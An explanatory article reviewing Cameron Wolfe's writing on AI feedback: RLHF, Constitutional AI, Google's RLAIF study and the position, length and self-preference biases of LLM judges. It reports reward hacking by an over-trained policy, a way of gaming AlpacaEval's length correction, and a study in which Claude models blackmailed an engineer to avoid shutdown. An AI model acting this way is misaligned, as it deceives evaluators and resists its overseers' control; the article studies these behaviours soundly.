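# Cameron R. Wolfe on AI feedback: Constitutional AI, RLAIF and language models as judges

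## Who Cameron Wolfe is and why he looked for a substitute for human labels

Cameron R. Wolfe is a machine-learning researcher at Netflix who writes *Deep (Learning) Focus*, a newsletter explaining AI research. Since 2023 he has written several times about AI feedback, which means using a language model instead of people to judge which of a language model's answers are good. Developers need these judgements to train models and to evaluate finished ones. The standard way to train on them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and developers train the model toward the kind people prefer. When a language model supplies some or all of the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

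Wolfe did his doctorate in computer science at Rice University between 2020 and 2023, under Anastasios Kyrillidis, and worked in industry throughout. His website, *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale…*, lists a long internship at Salesforce, a research post at Alegion, and then the job of Director of AI at Rebuy Engine, which he held from 2023 to 2024. Rebuy sells personalised search and product recommendations to online retailers. In 2024 he joined a team at Netflix that uses AI to help creative writers produce promotional text. His newsletter had over 51,000 subscribers by May 2026. A typical issue explains the background a newcomer needs, then describes the set-up and results of a handful of papers. Wolfe reports other people's experiments, choosing the papers and drawing his own conclusions from them.

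Four long articles are the core of Wolfe's writing on AI feedback. The first, *RLAIF*, dates from about autumn 2023. It explains Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise, revise and compare responses by written principles, and *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a Google study by Harrison Lee and colleagues that first appeared that September. On 22 July 2024 he turned from training to measurement with *Using LLMs for Evaluation* (2024), about prompting a strong model to act as an LLM judge, which scores or compares the outputs of language models. *Finetuning LLM Judges for Evaluation*, about training one's own judge, followed in late 2024. (The exact day is uncertain, but it was no earlier than 29 October, when hamel.dev published *Creating a LLM-as-a-Judge That Drives Business Results* (2024), a guide the article links to.) He returned to training with *Rubric-Based Rewards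 for RL*, published in *Deep (Learning) Focus* on 16 February 2026, this time using judges that score responses against explicit lists of criteria.

### From a human choice to a trained model

RLHF is a late step in training a language model. Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers to sample prompts and the model trains on those answers with the same next-token objective.

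In *The Story of RLHF*, Wolfe argues that developers should not stop at supervised fine-tuning. It raises the probability of text that people happened to write, but developers want good text, and a model that learns by imitation ends up roughly as good as its examples. People can often recognise a better answer than they would have written themselves, and RLHF makes use of that.

The developers have the fine-tuned model generate two or more responses to each prompt in a set. A human annotator picks the better response, or ranks them if there are more than two. A preference label records which of two responses the annotator preferred.

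Developers then use the labels to train a second model, the reward model. It usually starts as a copy of the language model, so it begins with the same knowledge of language. The developers replace the final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a prompt. They train the model to score the preferred response in each pair higher than the rejected one.

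Wolfe describes this objective in words, as a ranking loss. The usual formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of pairwise contests, and Nathan Lambert, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the resulting reward model the most common kind. For one labelled pair, as 1cademy's *Empirical Reward Model Loss Formula using Bradley-Terry Model* sets it out, the loss is

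loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r_chosen and r_rejected are the two scores. The sigmoid function σ turns their difference into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the response the annotator chose. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the difference is 1, the probability is σ(1) ≈ 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31 (using the natural logarithm). If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all the pairs, and a pair scored in the wrong order affects the weights more than one scored in the right order.

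The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt.

In the last stage, the developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model itself, now called the policy. Each token it generates is one step, the text so far is the state, and the episode ends when the response does. The reward model then scores the whole response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Early work usually used proximal policy optimization (PPO).

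Most versions add a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model that the policy started as. For a prompt x and a response y, the policy then maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the response, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the price of drift. Without the penalty the policy could wander into kinds of text that the reward model never saw in training, where its scores are least trustworthy.

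A 2020 study by Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI gave developers a reason to take this trouble. Stiennon's team fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts. In Wolfe's account, a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained with RLHF beat one about ten times as large that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

### The argument from cost

Wolfe points out that the reward model already saves human labour, because it scores the policy's outputs during reinforcement learning so that annotators don't have to. But people still have to make the labels that train the reward model, and Wolfe estimates that RLHF needs about ten times as many labels as supervised fine-tuning. His example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and trained with about 100,000 supervised fine-tuning examples and over a million human preference annotations. He takes both numbers from Meta's announcement.

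The loss function partly explains the gap. A preference label records one choice between two texts, which is at most one bit of information, while a written answer gives the model a target for every token. Ten times as many labels need not cost ten times as much, though, because choosing between two answers is quicker than writing a good one from scratch. Wolfe gives no price per label.

That count doesn't include all the work. Developers seldom run RLHF only once. Wolfe notes that Llama 2 went through five successive rounds, with fresh preference data collected along the way. Annotators also need managing. He describes extensive onboarding, a shared channel between annotators and researchers, and continual checks on how often the two groups agree. Labels from people who misunderstood the task would teach the reward model the wrong preferences.

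Wolfe writes in *RLAIF* that the need for so much human data is "(arguably) the main reason" that researchers on openly released models had explored RLHF less than others had. He is right to hedge, since he offers no survey of those researchers and his own writing suggests other causes. In *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)* he lists the expense of human preference data among the valid arguments against reinforcement learning, but he also mentions that many practitioners are unfamiliar with it or prefer supervised methods. Anthropic had also put a large preference dataset online in 2022, which was free to anyone willing to accept its prompts and annotators. Cost was plausibly a large part of the explanation, especially for anyone who needed labels for a new task, but Wolfe's claim that it was the main reason is a guess.

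The complaint about cost has held up better. More than two years later, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, Wolfe still lists the volume of preference data as the first difficulty with RLHF. Lambert names the operational complexity and cost of collecting this data as one of the two main challenges. He adds that academic studies find synthetic preference data, which a model labels, comparable to human data, while the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. This fits Wolfe's view of human data as something rich companies have and others lack. It also suggests that the companies with the most experience of both kinds of label don't consider them fully interchangeable.

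### Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant

Before turning to AI feedback, Wolfe spends a good part of the 2023 article on a study that didn't use it, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2022. Wolfe treats it as the precursor of Constitutional AI. The study is now part of the field's history. Its models had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, and Wolfe credits more recent progress in reasoning models largely to a different kind of reward, one that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests. The study still matters here because of how Anthropic organised the labels.

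Bai and colleagues collected two separate sets of preference data. For helpfulness, annotators asked the model for help with a text-based task, such as answering a question or writing something. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model by seeking help with a harmful goal or using toxic language, a practice known as red teaming. In both cases the model produced two responses, and the annotator marked which was better and how strongly they preferred it. The researchers trained the reward model only to rank the two responses correctly and did not use the strength of the preference. They also let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" in their own way instead of giving them detailed definitions, which made the dataset large and varied but meant that nobody could look up the standard behind the labels.

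The two aims conflicted. If a user asks how to break into a neighbour's house, the more helpful response gives usable instructions and the more harmless one declines. Reward models trained on one set of labels often did badly on the other. Policies had the same problem. A model trained to be helpful would comply with malicious requests, and one trained to be harmless tended to become evasive. The conflict was sharper in small models, but Bai and colleagues found that a large enough reward model trained on a mixture of both sets could do competitively on both.

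The effect of RLHF on a model's other abilities also depended on the model's size. Developers worried at the time about an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability caused by training for better behaviour. After RLHF, the smaller models scored lower on other benchmarks, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher. Wolfe writes in his opening summary of the study that the training compromised performance on no benchmark, but his own list of takeaways shows that this is true only of the large models. RLHF also worked on models already fine-tuned on code, and made them better at coding.

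Anthropic repeated the whole procedure about once a week. Annotators talked to the current model, the researchers trained on the new labels, and the annotators then talked to the improved model. This meant that people always compared the kind of responses the current model writes, whereas labels from a month earlier would describe an outdated model. It also meant that Anthropic needed human labour for as long as training continued. For harmlessness, it needed a steady supply of people willing to spend their working hours getting the model to say vile things and then comparing the results.

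Because the harmlessness labels were a separate set, Anthropic could change their source without changing the rest of the pipeline. It did so in December of the same year with Constitutional AI, which kept the human labels for helpfulness and used a language model to produce the harmlessness labels.

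## The 2023 article: Constitutional AI and Google's RLAIF

Constitutional AI has two stages. In the first, a model rewrites its own harmful answers, and developers fine-tune on the rewrites. In the second, a model produces the harmlessness labels. Written principles guide both stages. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, call these principles a constitution because they think every developer trains a model toward some principles, even if nobody writes them down. They wrote 16 for the rewriting stage and admit that they chose them ad hoc, for research.

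### Critique and revision

The process started with a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF on human helpfulness labels alone, so it tended to comply with harmful requests. The researchers gave it 182,831 red-teaming prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had written the rest. After the model answered a prompt, the researchers drew a principle at random and asked the model to criticise its answer by that principle, then rewrite the answer in light of the criticism. They did this four times per prompt, with a new draw each time. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an invented app. In its critique, the model notes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and in its revision it advises against the idea.

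The critiques were often inaccurate. In an example about shoplifting, the model's third critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already did. The revisions still helped, with the first usually removing most of the harmful content and later ones changing little. When the researchers scored the revisions with reward models trained on human labels, harmlessness rose with each round and helpfulness fell. They also tried asking for revisions without critiques, which worked less well for small models but about as well for large ones. They kept the critiques mainly because they let people see some of the model's reasoning.

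They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on all of the roughly 731,000 revisions, mixed with the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests. This model was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than one trained by RLHF on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The main purpose of this stage was to give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

### Comparisons and soft labels

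In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to each red-teaming prompt. Another model, usually one that has only been pretrained, receives the conversation, both responses as options A and B, and one of 16 principles for comparing responses. Under one of these principles, the model picks the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers convert the log-probabilities the model assigns to options A and B into a soft label, a preference expressed as a probability, instead of recording only which option it picks. Suppose the log-probabilities are −0.4 for A and −1.1 for B. Exponentiating gives 0.670 and 0.333, which add up to 1.003 because the logarithms are rounded. Dividing each by the sum gives a soft label of 0.67 for A and 0.33 for B.

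The reward model then trains toward those probabilities. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss for this pair is

loss = −0.67 log σ(d) − 0.33 log σ(−d),

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.67, or d ≈ 0.7. A hard label, which records only that A won, would give −log σ(d). That loss keeps falling as d grows, so training would push the two scores further and further apart even though the labelling model found the choice fairly close. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect that this is because the probabilities were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that the model was right about 70% of the time when it gave an option 70%.

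The reward model was trained on 182,831 of these AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied about 43% of the labels. The helpful model that wrote the critiques and revisions had also been trained on human labels.

### More harmless and less evasive

Crowdworkers evaluated the models by holding conversations in which two models answered at each turn and choosing the better answer. The researchers converted about 18,000 of these choices into Elo scores, ratings borrowed from chess in which only the differences between scores are meaningful. The model trained with AI feedback was significantly more harmless than the models trained on human labels, and it was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. It was also "virtually never evasive". It explained why it declined harmful requests, whereas Anthropic's earlier assistant often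 gave a stock refusal.

Part of this gain probably came from a change of instructions. When Anthropic collected its earlier human labels, it asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless response, which Bai and colleagues think rewarded evasion. For the new evaluation, it told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The RLHF policy was therefore trained on labels collected under the old instructions but evaluated under the new ones. Training it on human labels collected under the new instructions might have closed some of the gap.

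When trained too long on AI feedback, the policy became overly harsh about harmful requests, or added the same reassurance to most of its replies ("you are valid, valued, and cared for"). This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and the behaviour seemed to improve. The same correction with human labels would have needed new instructions and a new round of annotation.

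Wolfe describes most of this accurately, including the human helpfulness labels. He calls the result partial automation "with minimal performance degradation", which understates it, since harmlessness improved. He also writes that adding principles did not improve preference accuracy but did make responses more diverse. The researchers measured the harmlessness scores of revisions rather than preference accuracy, and they say they did not study diversity quantitatively.

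His remarks on chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, differ more from the paper. He says that it improved the revised responses, that averaging five samples gave a further small boost, and that it seemed "less helpful" during reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues report the improvement and the boost for a different task, picking the better response in 438 test comparisons. They describe critiques as a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, which may explain Wolfe's first remark, but critiques made little difference to the revisions of large models. In reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought labels made the policy slightly less helpful to users but slightly more harmless, whereas Wolfe's wording suggests that the technique simply worked less well.

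Wolfe also doesn't mention that a chain of thought usually ends by naming the better option, so the probability that follows is close to 0 or 1 and the label is no longer soft. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A label of 0.99 would train the reward model toward a score difference of about 4.6, compared with about 0.4 for a label of 0.6. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

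### Google's direct comparison

Lee and colleagues at Google set out to isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI ones, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They used no constitution or revision stage. They reused OpenAI's dataset of Reddit posts, which included about 92,000 pairs of summaries with human preference labels. They had the large version of Google's language model PaLM 2 label the same pairs, then trained one policy from the human labels and another from the AI labels. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned baseline, a much smaller PaLM 2. Wolfe covered the first version of this study, which dealt only with summarisation.

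The labelling prompt had up to four parts:

- a preamble describing the task
- optional worked examples
- the post and its two summaries
- an ending, "Preferred Summary=", after which the model would produce "1" or "2"

The researchers turned the log-probabilities of "1" and "2" into a soft label, as Anthropic had done with "A" and "B". For chain-of-thought labels, they first had the model write a rationale, then added it to the prompt and asked the model to choose.

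Google's researchers used three metrics. AI labeller alignment is the share of pairs on which the AI's choice matches the human one. Pairwise accuracy is how often a trained reward model gives the higher score to the summary that people preferred. Win rate is how often human evaluators prefer one policy's output to another's, and it is the only metric that measures the finished policy.

Evaluators preferred the RLAIF policy to the baseline 71% of the time and preferred the RLHF policy to the baseline 73% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers compared the two policies directly, evaluators preferred each one half the time. Evaluators also preferred both to the summaries that the Reddit posters had written, about 80% of the time.

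Wolfe reports these results but does not mention Lee and colleagues' caveat that both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for the baseline. Lee and colleagues estimated that at equal length the win rates would have been 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF. Since 50% would mean no improvement, length accounts for more than half of each policy's advantage by this estimate. The researchers call the correction imperfect. The two methods remain about equal after it, so the main finding stands.

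### What the longer version added

The first version left open whether the result would hold for other tasks. Lee and colleagues addressed this in an expanded version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2024, which added two dialogue tasks based on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpful dialogue, evaluators preferred RLAIF to the baseline 63% of the time and RLHF to the baseline 64% of the time. For harmless dialogue, they judged 88% of RLAIF responses harmless, against 76% for RLHF and 64% for the baseline.

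The team also tested whether RLAIF depends on the labeller being larger than the policy. When they repeated the summarisation experiment with a labeller the same size as the policy, evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. The researchers don't count this as strict self-improvement, because the labeller and the policy were different models and other models had written the summaries being labelled.

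In another experiment they dropped the reward model. During reinforcement learning, they asked the labeller to rate each summary from 1 to 10 and used its probabilities to compute an average,

score = Σ i · P(i), for i from 1 to 10,

which they rescaled to run from −1 to 1. If the labeller gives a probability of 0.2 to a rating of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the average is 7.1. This policy beat the baseline 74% of the time, and beat the policy trained with the same-size labeller and a reward model 60% of the time. The drawback is that the labeller has to run throughout training, which is expensive if it is larger than a reward model would be.

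The expanded version added an estimate that AI labels were more than ten times cheaper than human ones. It also reported that combining human and AI labels did no better than human labels alone, at least in the set-up the team tried.

### Is RLAIF "largely a prompt engineering problem"?

Wolfe concludes in 2023 that applying RLAIF successfully is "largely a prompt engineering problem", and that it produces models comparable to those from RLHF with "minimal (or no) human supervision". The Google study that he was summarising gives fairly weak support for the first claim. With the plainest prompt, the large PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels 76.1% of the time. With the best prompt, which combined detailed instructions and chain-of-thought reasoning, it agreed 78.0% of the time. The size of the labeller mattered far more. Using the best prompt, Lee and colleagues measured these rates:

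| Labeller | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Extra-Small | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 Small | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 Large | 78.0% |

The gap in agreement between the smallest and largest labellers is about eight times the gap between the plainest and best prompts. Some prompting choices did lower agreement considerably. Adding eight worked examples to the detailed instructions cut it from 77.4% to 69.8%, and sampling several chains of thought and averaging the results reduced it by more than five points. But a short question to a capable model worked nearly as well as the best prompt. For summarisation, Wolfe would have been more accurate if he had called RLAIF a problem of getting access to a strong enough model.

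Whether his claim about supervision is right depends on what counts as supervision. Google's RLAIF policy needed no human preference labels for its reward model. But Google's researchers chose the prompt by checking 2,851 AI labels against human ones, and they took the detailed instructions almost word for word from those that OpenAI had given its annotators. A developer with a new task and no human labels would have no such check. "Minimal" describes this fairly, because a few thousand labels for checking is far fewer than a full training set, but "no" supervision goes too far. Neither word fits Constitutional AI, which used 135,296 human comparisons. Bai and colleagues write that their ultimate goal is to make human supervision more efficient, transparent and targeted, not to remove it. They also warn that needing less human feedback makes it easier to deploy systems that people have not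 thoroughly tested and observed.

The article's main omission is bias in the labeller. Lee and colleagues gave PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, in opposite orders, and averaged the results, because the model sometimes favoured a summary for its place in the prompt. Wolfe describes the labelling procedure in detail but doesn't mention this step. Averaging also doesn't remove other biases, such as a preference for a confident tone, because the labeller will favour the more confident summary in either order.

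### Where human labels still matter

Nathan Lambert's view of AI feedback has changed in a way that bears on Wolfe's verdict. In *Beyond human data*, an early post on his newsletter Interconnects, he was at least as enthusiastic as Wolfe. He wrote that RLAIF needed no additional training data or human intervention and could be powerful even for small teams. He also said he would love to see reward models trained on human preferences compared with those trained on AI preferences, a comparison Google's study later provided.

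He is more cautious in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although the price gap has become very large. He estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while an AI label costs less than one cent. He advises beginners to try AI feedback first. But he expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually and doesn't think AI feedback will ever fully replace it.

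His reason is a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while the reverse is true of AI labels. Annotators disagree and make mistakes, but a larger dataset averages these out to the extent that they are random. A model's labels are more consistent, so its mistakes tend to recur throughout the dataset, and training on more of its labels reinforces them. The 78% agreement with human labels doesn't show whether the other 22% comes from noise or bias.

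Lambert considers people essential at the limits of what models can do and for establishing the correct answers against which developers measure models. He cites work in which the best results came from sending selected difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a related hybrid, which Li and colleagues developed in 2024 after finding that basic RLAIF made models more harmless but sometimes less correct. Lambert also admits that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a model's behaviour in real products. Wolfe's optimism is therefore best supported for tasks like summarisation, where a strong model can already recognise good work and human labels exist to confirm its judgements.

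### Anthropic's constitution since 2023

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list of standalone principles in its constitution with a long text that explains the reasons behind the values it wants its model Claude to have. The company argues that a model that learns these reasons will better handle situations that no rule anticipated. Claude still uses the constitution to rank possible responses, much as in 2022, but now also uses it to write other training data, including documents about the constitution, conversations in which it might be relevant, and responses that fit it.

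Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured the effect of some of this data on older Claude models. They placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

A separate dataset consisted of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it using the relevant part of the constitution, a method closely similar to the critique and revision of 2022. Models trained on the rewritten replies misbehaved in about 1% of tests, compared with 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting step.

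## The 2024 articles: language models as judges and their biases

Developers who change a model need to know whether its answers have improved. Asking people after every change is slow and expensive, but an LLM judge can evaluate the answers within minutes. In *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, Wolfe discusses RLAIF only briefly and writes much more about bias, which he had left out of the 2023 article.

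### Three ways to ask for a score

In pairwise scoring, the judge receives a question with two responses and picks the better one or declares a tie. In pointwise scoring, it receives one response and scores it, for example from 1 to 5. Reference-guided scoring adds a correct or exemplary answer to either kind of prompt.

Wolfe thinks the choice depends on the application. He considers pairwise scoring more stable, because comparing two answers is easier than giving one answer a score, but he objects that it doesn't scale. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons per question, which is 45 for ten models and 4,950 for a hundred. But developers don't always need every pair. AlpacaEval, a benchmark he covers in the same article, compares each model with one fixed baseline, so the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of models.

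Pointwise scoring suits cases with only one response to judge. In the late-2024 article, Wolfe adds that it suits objective criteria such as factuality, since an answer usually either meets them or doesn't, while pairwise scoring suits subjective ones. However, pointwise scoring requires the judge to keep to a consistent scale of its own. To help with this, Wolfe suggests describing what each score means, adding worked examples, or averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, as Google did when it dropped the reward model.

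Reference answers help most with questions that the judge might get wrong. In the study that Wolfe relies on most, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 grade pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders. It accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of the 20 trials. Failures fell to 6 when the researchers asked it to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when they had it solve the problem separately and then pasted that solution into the grading prompt. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems alone, but wrong answers in the prompt misled it.

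### How often GPT-4 agreed with people

For their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, coding and roleplay. Six models answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. The researchers also used 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response.

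On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Wolfe rounds the agreement to 80% and concludes that strong judges "can very accurately measure human preferences". He finds this unsurprising, since developers train most models on human preferences.

The 85% figure excludes ties and pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, which together make up 36% of the votes. When these are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66%, compared with 63% between people and 33% by chance. GPT-4 still agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, but neither figure is very high. GPT-4's agreement with people also depended on how different the two models were, rising from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer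 comparing two versions of the same model will usually get agreement near the lower end of that range.

Pointwise scoring seems less fragile in the same data than Wolfe implies. With ties left out, GPT-4's pointwise scores also agreed with people 85% of the time, although pointwise scoring produced more ties.

### Position bias

In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT judge 80 pairs of answers, each with one answer from ChatGPT itself and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Vicuna won 2 of the 80 comparisons when its answer came first and 66 when it came second, even though the prompt told the judge not to let the order affect its verdict.

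Wolfe writes that the results are "entirely dependent" on the position of the answers. This is nearly true when ChatGPT judges Vicuna's answers against its own, but he adds that GPT-4 was less affected, especially when one answer was clearly better. With GPT-4 as judge, Vicuna's win rate against ChatGPT was 51.3% when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. When Vicuna was compared with the much weaker Alpaca-13B, swapping the answers changed only 4 of GPT-4's 80 verdicts.

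The remedy, which Google's researchers had also used, is to score the answers in both orders and average the results. Suppose the judge gives whichever answer comes first one extra point, and two answers each deserve a 7. They score 8 and 7 in one order and 7 and 8 in the other, so both average 7.5. A stricter version counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and a tie otherwise.

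Wang and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing the judges' verdicts with the majority view of three annotators:

| Method | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| One evaluation, score before explanation | 52.7% | 44.4% |
| Six evaluations in one order, explanation first | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| Three evaluations in each order, explanation first | 62.5% | 58.7% |

The last two methods use the same number of evaluations, so the difference between them, 1.6 points for GPT-4 and 3.1 for ChatGPT, is the gain from scoring both orders. Most of the improvement came from asking for the explanation first and averaging several samples. The individual annotators matched the majority 71.7% of the time on average, partly because their own votes counted towards it. Scoring both orders removes the unfair advantage an answer gets from its position, but it can't make a judge better at recognising the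 stronger answer.

Position bias persisted in later models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) and found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped. Random error alone is unlikely to produce a figure that high. If a judge independently picks a given answer with probability p each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's verdicts differed on 78.8% of pairs. Scoring both orders turns all of these pairs into ties, which makes Gemma fairer but leaves few usable verdicts.

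Newer models may show less position bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias is worst in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters, and that position makes almost no difference when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. The study examined the order of answer options and of information in a prompt, rather than the order of two responses being compared, so developers still have reason to measure how often their own judge changes its verdict when the responses are swapped.

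### Verbosity bias

Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias with 23 answers that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in 2.

GPT-4 did well on this crude test, but length still affected its judgments. AlpacaEval uses a version of GPT-4 to compare models' answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with those it gave when told to be concise or detailed. Its win rate against its ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

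Their remedy is to estimate how much length contributes to a win and then remove that part. They fit the judge's verdicts with

P(win) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term),

where σ is the sigmoid function from the reward-model loss. The model term represents the general quality of the model, and the instruction term how hard the task is for the baseline. The researchers then set the length term to zero. If the length term for one answer is 0.8 and the other two add up to −0.2, the predicted chance of winning is σ(0.6) ≈ 65% before the correction and σ(−0.2) ≈ 45% after it. (Wolfe calls this a linear regression, but it is a logistic one, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.)

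After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Open models trained with RLHF fell furthest in the ranking, which is consistent with the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

The correction introduced a new way to cheat. If a developer cuts a model's worst answers down to a few characters, the regression can attribute their losses to length. Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs and raised the score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced the inflated score to 12.2%. The method also assumes that answers should be compared as if they were equally long, which is questionable when users want detail.

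### Self-preference

Wolfe writes that a judge "may" favour an answer for its position or length, but that it "tends to" favour answers it wrote itself, so his wording is firmest for the bias with the weakest evidence. He takes the list of biases from Zheng and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers concluded that their study "cannot determine" whether models favour their own answers.

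Wolfe also reports an experiment by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had GPT-4 compare its own answers with those of GPT-3. GPT-4 preferred its own answer in 87.76% of cases, while people preferred it in 47.61%. Wolfe points out that people could declare a tie but GPT-4 had to pick a winner. That difference could explain the whole gap. If people had declared a tie in 45% of cases, for instance, they would have chosen GPT-4's answer in about 87% of the rest.

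A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better. To account for this, Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues' *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models to measure quality, and counts a judge as biased only if it favours its own answers more than those models do. This method depends on the three models being fair.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, identified a further problem. A judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer, so it will sometimes vote for its own wrong answer by mistake. The researchers took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and measured the probability that it voted for its own answer anyway. They then replaced its answer with another model's inferior answer, kept the rival's answer the same, and measured again:

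self-preference = P(vote for own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer).

Wolfe's example of self-preference bias is that GPT-4 gives high scores to its own outputs. In two small tests on news summaries, however, GPT-4 was 18 and 23 percentage points less likely to choose its own worse summary than another model's. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B chose its own worse answers with a probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 points higher than for other models' worse answers. After correcting for how often judges chose other models' worse answers, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained across 37,448 comparisons, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance.

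Some self-preference remained. Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by about 19 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Larger models tended to show more of the bias, and developers usually pick large models as judges. Having the judge reason before its verdict, which Wolfe recommends for accuracy, didn't reliably reduce the bias. For subjective tasks, the researchers had to rely on other models to judge which answer was worse, so those estimates are less certain.

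Awuni and colleagues looked for a wider form of the bias, in which a judge favours other models of its own family. In their 9,312 judgements, no judge scored its own outputs. The bias is the difference between the support a judge gave its own family's answers and the support the other judges gave those same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the possible support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a bias of 7.6 points. The Yi judge had the same bias, since it gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the other judges gave them 42.1%. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families is misleading because some families' answers are better than others. That comparison would put the Qwen judge's bias at 16 points, since it gave other families an average of 46.0%, and the Yi judge's near zero, since it gave them about 50%.

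The average over the four families was 6.7 points, and it didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for answer length or for human annotators' verdicts. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from a judge's own family was easier for it to predict, with each token getting about twice the probability on average, and controlling for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers warn that this correlation doesn't show what causes the bias.

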